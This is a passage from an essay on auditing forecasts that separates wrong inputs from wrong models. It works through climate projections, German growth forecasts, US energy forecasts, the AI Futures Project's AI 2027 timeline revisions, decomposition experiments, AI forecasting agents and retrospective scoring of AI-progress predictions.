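The first bracket is the input error and the second is the model error. They can have opposite signs. One of the invented forecasts in the first section had half of buyers going electric in the year the price gap with petrol cars disappears, which it put at 2035. Suppose the price gap actually disappeared in 2031 and electric cars reached half of sales in 2034. The forecast was only a year out, but with the true prices the model gives 2031, which is three years too early. The forecaster was four years too pessimistic about prices and three years too optimistic about buyers. These errors nearly cancelled, so correcting the prices without changing the rest of the model will make the next forecast worse.

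The test needs inputs that people can measure separately from the outcome. It is of little use for the other electric-car forecast, in which the odds grow by a constant factor, because we can learn the actual factor only from car sales. A rerun with that factor would match the sales almost automatically.

An asserted outcome can't be rerun, because it has no calculation behind it. Someone who simply announced in 2025 that half of new cars would be electric by 2035 would also be a year out in this example, but they could blame prices, buyers or the government and nobody could check whether they were right.

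### Climate projections with the actual forcings

Climate projections suit this test because they combine physics with guesses about human behaviour. Climate scientists study how much the planet warms when the atmosphere changes, but they have no special ability to predict how much fuel people will burn. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separated the physics from the guesses for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, and compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended.

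On a plain comparison of warming over time, 10 of the 17 were consistent with the measurements, meaning the difference was within the 95% margin of uncertainty. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

The corrected comparison uses *forcing*, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by greenhouse gases and other outside influences. Hausfather and colleagues didn't rerun the old programs. They took a shortcut, dividing the warming in each projection by the forcing it had assumed, and doing the same for the real world:

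*implied warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing*

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened.

The best-known projection to benefit was James Hansen's from 1988, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario he considered most plausible overstated warming by about 54%. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the central estimate of actual forcing, largely because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the excess forcing explains more than half of the overshoot, and the model warmed roughly 21% too much for a given forcing, which is within the margin of uncertainty.

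J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, by contrast, did worse after the correction. On Hausfather and colleagues' skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change, it scored 0.91 on warming over time but 0.41 after the correction, and it was one of the three that failed the corrected test. Several models of the early 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made the simulated planet respond too strongly to forcing. They also ignored every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. These mistakes offset each other, much as in the electric-car example.

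The correction raised the skill scores of some projections and lowered those of others, so the average was 0.69 both before and after it. All 17 scored above zero on both measures, which means they beat the no-change forecast that Green and Armstrong recommended.

The count of 14 slightly overstates how well the models did, because the actual forcing isn't known precisely and a wider margin of uncertainty makes it easier for a projection to pass. The shortcut also assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing, which fails when forcing changes abruptly. Hansen's low-emissions scenario, in which forcing stays roughly flat after 2000, failed the corrected test for this reason, although his other two scenarios came from the same model and passed. Running the original model with the actual gas levels would avoid this problem.

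### German growth forecasts

Economic forecasters also depend on events they don't try to explain. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019), in *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, collected 1,390 forecasts of German economic growth by 12 institutions, for the years 1992 to 2018. The forecasts extend at most two years ahead, so they aren't long-range, but there are enough of them for statistical analysis. Many of the institutions stated their assumptions about oil prices, the exchange rate and world trade growth, but only about 620 of the forecasts came with all three.

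The institutions don't publish how they turn assumptions into forecasts, so Engelke and colleagues couldn't rerun the forecasts. Instead, they used a regression to estimate how the squared error in a growth forecast rises with the squared errors in its assumptions. Over 75% of the variation in squared forecast errors was associated with the assumption errors. Setting all the assumption errors to zero would have cut the typical forecast error (the root mean square) from 1.52% to 1.13%.

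The squared error falls from 2.31 to 1.28, or by 45%, which is less than the 75% of the variation linked to the assumptions. The two results come from different versions of the regression. The 75% comes from a simple version, in which a bad year for everybody can look like the effect of bad assumptions. The 1.13% error comes from a version that allows for differences between years and between institutions, which leaves less of the error to be explained by the assumptions.

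In 2009 world trade fell by about 13% and German output by more than 5%, and hardly anyone had assumed or forecast anything like it. Leaving out the forecasts for that year cuts the estimated effect of errors in the trade assumptions by about two-thirds, though the effect remains statistically significant. Engelke and colleagues also warn that their estimates are causal only if forecasters set their assumptions before their growth forecasts. An institution that expects a German boom might instead raise its assumption about world trade to match.

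To address this problem, Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025), in *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, used the average trade error of the *other* institutions for the same year as an instrumental variable. This is meant to isolate the part of an institution's trade error that its own growth forecast couldn't have caused. They combined it with double machine learning, which first removes the influence of factors such as the forecast's timing and the institution that made it, without assuming that these influences are linear. They concluded that ordinary regression had understated the importance of trade errors. In the simplest versions, which use the instrument without machine learning, the estimated effect rises from about 0.08 to about 0.105. An assumption that is four points out then adds 1.7 to the squared growth error instead of 1.3. The effect of oil price errors remained ambiguous,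 and in some versions they seemed to reduce the growth error.

The instrument handles reverse causation well, because a single institution's growth forecast can hardly cause everyone else's trade errors. It handles common shocks less well. A financial crisis can make every institution wrong about trade while also hurting German companies directly, for instance by cutting off their loans, and the method would count that damage as an effect of the trade assumption. A true rerun, in which each institution put the correct figures into its own model, would separate the two effects and would be easy for the institutions to do.

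### Assumption drag

The political scientist William Ascher pointed out in 1978 that forecasters who used wrong inputs often could have known better, which makes the error harder to forgive. He used the term *assumption drag* for the continued use of core assumptions after they have gone out of date. American population forecasters, for instance, kept assuming low birth rates for some years after the baby boom had begun. Some delay is sensible, because one or two unusual years may mean nothing, but forecasters can keep an assumption even after there is no reasonable doubt that it is out of date.

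Long-range forecasts of American energy use show how large an error this can cause. In a 2002 review, Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey examined forecasts of the country's energy use in 2000 that had been made at least two decades ahead. Most were too high, and actual use was at the very bottom of the range that forecasters had published in the 1970s. The reviewers' main example of what went wrong was that forecasters didn't foresee the economy becoming more energy-efficient in response to that decade's oil embargoes. They also found that forecasters had systematically underestimated the uncertainty in their forecasts.

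A rough rerun suggests that wrong inputs were not the only problem. For decades before 1973, energy use had grown almost as fast as the economy. Between 1973 and 2000, the economy grew about 2.3-fold, while energy use rose by only about 30%. A forecaster in 1973 who knew exactly how much the economy would grow, but assumed that energy use would keep pace, would have forecast a 130% rise in energy use. The forecast would have been far too high despite the correct input, because the model's structure included an outdated assumption of a fixed link between energy use and output. Updating the growth figures every year without questioning that link would not have corrected the error.

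### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has revised its assumptions more often and more publicly than most forecasters. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the first months of their AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%.

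The predictions behind the average differed widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the story had scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They give reasons for preferring the lower figures, but the choice of method changes the result at least as much as the extra months of data did.

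A grade like this measures how far a story has fallen behind but doesn't show why. To find out why, Lifland and Kokotajlo had to go back to the model published with the story. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of that model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph that had accompanied the story. AI's help with research was well behind schedule because they had started the model with too high an estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

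### The successor model and its revisions

By then the group had replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, describes three stages. In the first, companies develop an *Automated Coder*, an AI system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which makes human researchers obsolete as well. This requires *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI systems improve their successors without human help.

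This model still uses time horizons, but now to determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. It then calculates when a company will have that much, accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff and for AI's help with research along the way.

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The group attributed this mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, more than to new evidence. It now expected less speed-up before coding is fully automated. Lifland then moved his own model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He noted that a similar adjustment to the previous model had looked wise in retrospect.

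The dates then moved earlier again. These are the medians for an Automated Coder:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | New model of AI's help with research |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new ways of estimating the requirement |

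Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, list four main changes behind the April figures. They switched to METR's revised measurements and added three new AI models. They lowered their estimates of the current doubling time of horizons from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

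The doubling time came largely from data, while the required horizon came from one person's impression, so it is useful to know which change mattered more. Suppose the current horizon is one hour and nothing else in the model affects growth. Reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes about 12.6 doublings. That takes 69 months if the doubling time is 5.5 months, and 50 months if it is four. Lowering the requirement to one year then saves another six months. In this simplified version, the shorter doubling time, which had better evidence behind it, accounts for about three-quarters of the 25 months saved.

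In August the group added two alternatives to time horizons, described by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They give a simple version with three inputs. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

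*wait = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months*

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The starting value of 2 is a compromise between sources that disagree widely. A METR study found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, but people may well overestimate how much their tools help. The formula gives May 2029 with a value of 1.2 and September 2027 with a value of 4, so the choice of source for this one input can move the date by about 20 months.

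The three methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. They share the rest of the model, including its account of how much AI speeds up research before one exists. The group took the methods' similar dates as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness, but this agreement is no evidence that the shared part is right.

### The miss of November 2026

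Less than three months later, new evidence counted against the shared part. METR studied AI research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, this implies that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

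Their forecasts changed substantially. In August, Kokotajlo had put even odds on a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029, but now every author thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The "actual" value here is itself an estimate for one company, with a wide range. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times its historical rate and AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.2, and the August model would look much less wrong. The estimate is also evidence against the December revision, which had moved the forecast later partly by lowering the expected speed-up from AI. It doesn't vindicate the original model, which had its own errors in the speed-up.

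The group used several methods to produce new dates. In one, a variation on the rerun, it kept the August model and its full ranges of inputs but discarded the simulated futures that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median was later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because this ruled out many of the futures in which progress was accelerating fastest. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

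Filtering keeps the model's structure fixed, so it attributes the whole forecast error to the inputs. That is risky when so few of the simulated futures came close to what METR estimated. If the model omits a cause, filtering will select whichever unusual inputs best reproduce that cause's effects, and those inputs may give poor forecasts for later years.

Lifland and colleagues considered both different input values and changes to the model's structure. One of their leading candidate explanations concerned the coding done by systems close to full automation. They called this analysis highly preliminary and couldn't reach a strong conclusion about which explanation was right. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was similarly unsure of the cause. He thought AI might be helping with coding more than he had expected, or be better at research itself, or that it might be something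 else.

Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) argues that computing power for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. The cause matters because a speedup from AI doing research should grow as AI improves, whereas one from running more experiments lasts only as long as the company can keep adding chips. Rerunning the August model with Anthropic's actual computing power for experiments would show how much of the miss this explains, but AI companies rarely publish such figures. Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings before becoming less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them, also points out that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research. It gives no reason to think that an AI able to do that work will quickly master everything else, which many people who forecast later dates doubt.

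In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that many of November's revisions look less like responses to new evidence than like people correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. That would be assumption drag, although outsiders had good reason to discount the companies' claims about themselves until METR had checked them. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

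### Revising inputs to protect a conclusion

Forecasters have to revise their inputs, but they can also use revisions to protect a conclusion. The forecast with a growth factor of 1.15 takes electric cars from 20% of sales in 2025 to about 27.5% in 2028 and half in 2035. Suppose the share in 2028 turns out to be 24%. The odds have grown by a factor of only 1.08 a year, and at that rate electric cars won't reach half of sales until about 2043. A forecaster attached to 2035 can keep that date by raising the growth factor for the remaining seven years to 1.18. The change is small, and cheaper batteries might justify it, but the forecaster has responded to slower growth than expected by assuming faster growth than originally forecast.

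The more inputs a model has, the easier it is to adjust them to save its conclusion, because some combination of plausible values will usually reproduce the old date. One safeguard is to require evidence for each change that is independent of the resulting date, such as a new measurement of battery prices. Another is a backcast, which checks the revised model against past events and will often fail if an input was adjusted to save the conclusion. Forecasters can also change one input at a time and publish each result, so readers can see which change moved the date.

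Separating wrong inputs from a wrong model requires the original version of the forecast. A dated public record lets other people rerun the forecast as it stood, and makes it hard for the forecaster to misremember it as less confident than it was. The AI Futures Project keeps its past forecasts on its website, labeled by date. In November, anyone could look up what the group had expected in August, and the group itself used that forecast to show how badly its model had done.

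The record also gives some evidence about motive. A group that only wanted to defend 2027 probably would not have published a model in December 2025 that moved the date years later. Its members might still have accepted METR's estimate more readily because it moved their forecast back to the year in their title. The record can't rule this out, and a revision made publicly can still be poorly justified.

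Sometimes the record supports the forecaster. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) dated *AI 2027* 3 April 2025. In a note dated 22 November, they wrote that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later. The timelines document published with the original story gives Lifland's overall median as 2030, which is evidence that the note was not just an excuse made more than seven months later.

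## Whether stated assumptions make forecasts more accurate

Publishing the assumptions behind a forecast lets other people find out why it went wrong, but forecasters who write their assumptions down may not make better forecasts. Cotra's report was unusually easy to check, yet one of its main inputs was badly wrong. Someone who only asserts a date might know more than a modeller or have better judgement.

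To test whether stated assumptions make forecasts more accurate, researchers need to compare forecasts made with and without explicit steps, preferably on the same questions, and then wait for the answers. The wait is a serious obstacle for forecasts that cover decades, so most of the evidence comes from quiz questions, events a few days away and forecasts of up to ten years.

### Breaking a question into parts

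The early experiments used quantities that the researchers could look up. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. About half the students gave a single figure. The others estimated components such as the population, average family size and the share of families with cameras, which the researchers then combined. To measure the error, the researchers divided the larger of the estimate and the true figure by the smaller, so an estimate of half or double the true figure is off by a factor of two.

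Estimates built from parts were significantly more accurate in nine of 13 comparisons and slightly less accurate in one. Breaking a question into parts helped most with the questions students knew least about. Students could already estimate the number of American families fairly well, so using parts made almost no difference there. For the weight of tobacco the country produced, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of estimates built from parts.

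Later experiments showed that the method can also reduce accuracy. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave ten such problems to 280 people. These are the geometric mean errors on seven of the problems.

| Quantity | Direct estimate off by a factor of | Estimate from parts off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
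| Area of the US, in square miles | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 |

The parts reduced the error on five of the six problems whose answers were in the millions or billions, though only three of these improvements were statistically significant. They increased the error on three of the four problems with small answers.

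MacGregor and Armstrong argue that breaking a question into smaller parts helps because people have little feel for very large numbers and can avoid guessing one. As an example, they cite a misprint in the 1975 paper that turned 66.5 million postcards sent to a Philadelphia radio station into 66.5 billion. Other researchers repeated the figure without questioning it. Breaking up the question about Argentine immigrants had no such advantage, since the answer was only 2,800 and people disagreed about each part as much as about the total.

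Multiplying parts also multiplies their errors. Suppose a direct guess is typically off by a factor of ten, and a forecaster replaces it with the product of four parts. If the errors in the parts are independent, some will cancel, and the product is as accurate as the direct guess when each part is typically off by a factor of about 3.2. If all four errors go in the same direction, each part has to be within a factor of about 1.8 to match the direct guess. The multiple-stage fallacy produces probabilities that are too low because the forecaster is too cautious about every part, so the errors all go in the same direction.

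MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends decomposition mainly for highly uncertain quantities and gives the same warning about correlated errors. *Forecasting Methods and Principles* (Armstrong and Green, 2017) reports that the review found decomposition reduced error by 42% across three studies. The effect varies so much between problems that a forecaster can't count on that average.

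The students were estimating facts that already existed, but the method has also done well on real forecasts. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum tested it in *Decomposition by Causal Forces* on 12 annual series, including car accidents and sales of personal computers, forecasting up to ten years ahead. They were interested in series that different causes push in opposite directions. For example, road deaths are pushed up as people drive more every year and pushed down as each mile gets safer. A forecaster can project the miles and the deaths per mile separately, then multiply them. The method more than halved the typical error for the nine series that at least partly met the conditions for using it, and made little difference for the other three.

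In most of this work the researchers chose the parts, and chose them well, but long-range forecasters have to choose their own. A small trial within the 1975 study compared 11 students who broke two problems down themselves with 11 who received a ready-made breakdown. The first group did worse on both problems, though the differences weren't statistically significant.

### AI forecasts a week ahead

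AI systems allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can give the same model two sets of instructions. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three models this way. Under the ordinary instructions, an AI agent searched the web, weighed the evidence in prose and gave a probability. Under the structured instructions, called AuditForecast, the agent first worked out a base probability, using a quantitative model if one suited the question. It then listed developments the base probability didn't cover, gave each a multiplier and applied the multipliers to the odds.

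One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The structured agent started from a price of $296.71, so the shares had to rise by 1.1%. It estimated the standard deviation of a day's movement at 1.53%, which gave a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. It lowered the odds because stock futures were weak and because the shares had repeatedly passed $300 during the day only to fall back by the close. It raised them slightly for Apple's strong earnings:

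*0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 ≈ 0.229*

Odds of 0.229 equal a probability of about 19%. Three agents designed for longer research gave 75%, 45% and 43%. The shares closed below $300.

One question is too few to test accuracy, but the 45% forecast shows how prose can hide a mistake. The agent that forecast 45% assumed that the shares needed to rise 0.7% and that daily movements had a standard deviation of about 1%. Those assumptions imply a chance of about 24%, but the agent put it at 30% to 40%. It then discussed momentum and market risks and settled on 45%, which is above its own range.

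Cao and colleagues compared the set-ups using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Most of the questions came from Polymarket and Kalshi, two markets where people bet on events, so the markets' prices provide a third set of forecasts.

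| AI model and market | Prose | Structured | Market prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Polymarket | 0.1342 | 0.1225 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4, Kalshi | 0.1028 | 0.0870 | 0.1060 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Polymarket | 0.1387 | 0.1270 | 0.1494 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Kalshi | 0.1280 | 0.1074 | 0.1060 |
| Gemini-3-flash, Polymarket | 0.1603 | 0.1420 | 0.1617 |
| Gemini-3-flash, Kalshi | 0.1699 | 0.1284 | 0.1166 |

The structured set-up did better in all six cases, cutting the score by between 8% and 24%, but the gain depended on the subject. With GPT-5.4 on Polymarket, the score for questions about cryptocurrencies fell from 0.1599 to 0.1257. For sports it fell only from 0.2538 to 0.2517, and the agent would have done slightly better by answering 50% every time. Financial analysts have standard formulas for the chance that a price will pass a threshold, and these seem to account for much of the accuracy. On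 369 threshold questions, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and all the later adjustments improved this only to 0.0938.

Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time, an exercise known as ablation, using GPT-5.4 on 37 events.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 0.0764 |
| Base probability with no adjustments | 0.0802 |
| Adjustments in percentage points instead of odds | 0.0807 |
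| Agent combines the evidence in prose | 0.0815 |
| No check that a development is missing from the base probability | 0.0817 |
| No check that the developments are independent | 0.0824 |

Taken at face value, the results show that an agent that calculated a good base probability and then weighed the remaining evidence in prose did slightly worse than if it had ignored that evidence. But these gaps are tiny for a sample of 37 events. A single question could produce the whole difference between the full procedure and the prose version, if one gave 30% and the other 53% to something that didn't happen. The main comparison is much stronger evidence because it uses hundreds of questions for each model.

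That ablation still doesn't isolate the effect of stating assumptions, because the structured instructions also told agents to look for a suitable model, find the data it needed and do the arithmetic in code. In another ablation, agents that chose the model before searching needed about half as many searches and got a better base probability than agents that searched first. An agent that did all this privately and published only the answer would presumably be just as accurate. Requiring agents to show the steps may be useful mainly because it is hard to fill in the form without carrying them out.

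All the questions were settled within a week of the forecast. A share's recent volatility is a good guide to how much its price will move over the next few days, but no formula can estimate as reliably the chance that AI will automate most office work by 2040. A model's structure also rarely becomes outdated within a week, as the assumption of a fixed link between energy use and economic growth did after 1973.

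Short-range forecasts also provide feedback much faster. The agents had recorded their steps, so Cao and colleagues could have an AI judge compare the agents' adjustments on share-price questions with later events. The judge found that 73% of the adjustments went in the right direction and that the agents overstated the importance of developments more often than they understated it. The agents also left a ceasefire involving Iran out of about half the forecasts from a period when it was driving the market. Making forecasts checkable could eventually make them more accurate by helping forecasters correct such habits. Someone who forecasts every week could do this within a month or two, while someone who forecasts twenty years ahead may get only one chance in a career.

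Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. He says researchers still need to learn how quickly this performance declines on less conventional questions, such as conditional questions about what would happen if a particular party won an election.

### Energy costs and other longer forecasts

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The first were cost ranges that experts had given earlier. The second were forecasts that simple models would have made from the data available in various past years.

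Some of the models used *Wright's law*, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, three doublings reduce the cost to 0.8³, or about 51%, of its starting value. Others used a general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The experts considered whatever they thought relevant, including developments not yet reflected in the data, but they didn't have to explain how they got from these considerations to a forecast cost.

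The models did better overall than the experts. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from a climate research institute that took part, reports that their median forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods were too pessimistic about five of the six. The models assumed that costs would keep falling at the historical rate, but government support and growing markets made them fall faster. This stated assumption was wrong in the same direction as the experts' unstated ones, but by a smaller amount.

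Six related technologies over at most ten years is a small sample, and the researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. The comparison also leaves out technologies that barely exist. Experts are often the only source of forecasts for these, because Wright's law needs a production record.

Even then, forecasters can ask experts for the inputs *x* in *y = f(x; s)* and calculate the outcome *y*. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. The method then uses past technologies with similar ratings to estimate the rate at which costs should fall. When they tested it on solar and wind power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs 83% to 100% of the time. Experts seem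 to be much better at describing a technology than at predicting its cost.

To study accuracy over longer periods, researchers have to score old forecasts. In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues did this to test nine attributes that might affect accuracy. Only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and forecasts of the near future were more accurate than forecasts of the distant future. But a larger share of the events that experts predicted had happened by the time of the study. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

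The forecasters in that study chose their own methods, which makes the result hard to interpret. People tend to use quantitative methods on technologies with long, regular records, such as the speed of computers, and those technologies may be easier to forecast by any method. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, by contrast, both kinds of agent answered the same questions.

Expert judgement can be accurate over long periods. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti scored 1990s forecasts of the weapons and equipment of 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Accuracy depended heavily on whether a forecast concerned handling information or producing physical effects. The study didn't include competing forecasts from explicit models, so it doesn't show whether those would have done better. Its results are still a reason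 not to dismiss a long-range forecast just because it lacks a calculation.

### Simple and complex methods

Forecasters who try to state every assumption may end up with a very large model, and the added complexity can make their forecasts less accurate. In *Simple Versus Complex Forecasting* (2015), Green and Armstrong reviewed 32 papers that compared simple methods with complex ones. None of the papers favoured complexity on balance, and in the 25 with numerical comparisons, complexity raised forecast error by 27% on average.

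Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can easily understand it, so their finding supports stating assumptions that are few enough for a reader to follow, but not publishing fifty inputs and a thousand lines of code. Mistakes are also harder to find in a complicated model. The interpolation error in the *AI 2027* model went unnoticed until someone ran a backcast.

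Armstrong was an author of both sets of quiz experiments, the test on annual series and this review, so much of the evidence comes from one research programme that has long favoured simple, structured methods. Green and Armstrong's no-change forecast for the climate also shows that a method can be too simple. A forecaster can test whether added detail improves accuracy by running both the simple and complex versions and recording the results.

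### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Some recent evidence seems to favour forecasters who assert outcomes without stating their assumptions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months, including his own. Almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. The general public and *superforecasters*, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies, who mostly just announced what was coming, had expected progress to be only a little faster than it was.

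| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
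| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different survey and found its median forecasts mostly about right, so "almost everyone" is too strong even for the test scores. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, which they underestimated by 20 percentage points.

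Whether forecasters seem to have underestimated AI progress can depend on which questions are chosen and which years they cover. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as the growth of computing power. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after six years at a survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of the pace "just right". Todd looked at a period when AI progress sped up. If one cause raised scores on many tests together, ten forecasts that were all too slow are closer to one mistake than to ten. Someone who always predicts rapid progress, whatever the evidence, will score well when progress is fast and badly when it is slow.

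Company leaders may also have been right for reasons that don't apply to other people's assertions. They see their own unreleased models, and they can use money and staff to make a prediction come true. People who expected slow progress were also less likely to be running an AI company in the first place.

The result also depends on which assertions are counted. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. But *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades predictions individually, includes Aidan McLau's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of open problems, during 2025. OpenAI published a solution to one about nine months after that deadline. Measured by how early or late people were, McLau did far better than the researchers whose median was 2054. On the question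 he answered, his Brier score is 0.36 (lower is better), while a sceptic who gave it 1% would score 0.0001. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, predicted that no system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025, and the same list marks his prediction as correct.

Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18. At the slow end, that is a third of the predicted pace, a large error when the rule is applied to a prediction about the next decade. By a similar measure, Todd estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a little faster than Lifland and Kokotajlo's own grading. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, and it came with a published model.

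The groups Todd compared didn't differ consistently in whether they stated their assumptions. A superforecaster who enters 32% on a website has usually shown no more of their reasoning than a chief executive making a prediction on stage. Todd's results are therefore useful for seeing who expected fast progress, but they provide very little evidence about whether an explicit method would have helped.

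One of his questions allows a rough test. Most forecasters on the panel he joined in August 2025 expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April 2026. The horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025, so reaching three hours took about 3.6 doublings. METR's seven-month doubling time, from the trend since 2019, gives a date of April 2027. Its doubling time of three and a half months, from the trend since 2024, gives April 2026, the correct month.

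The panel's answer falls between the two. Todd says his own early forecasts were often about halfway between the slower and faster trends, because he couldn't tell whether the faster one would last. Writing out the calculation would have shown that the choice between two published numbers moved the date by a year, and that each new METR measurement was evidence about which to use. It wouldn't have shown whether the faster trend would last, and a forecaster who chose the seven-month figure would have done worse than the panel.

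## An audit procedure, applied to a story without a model

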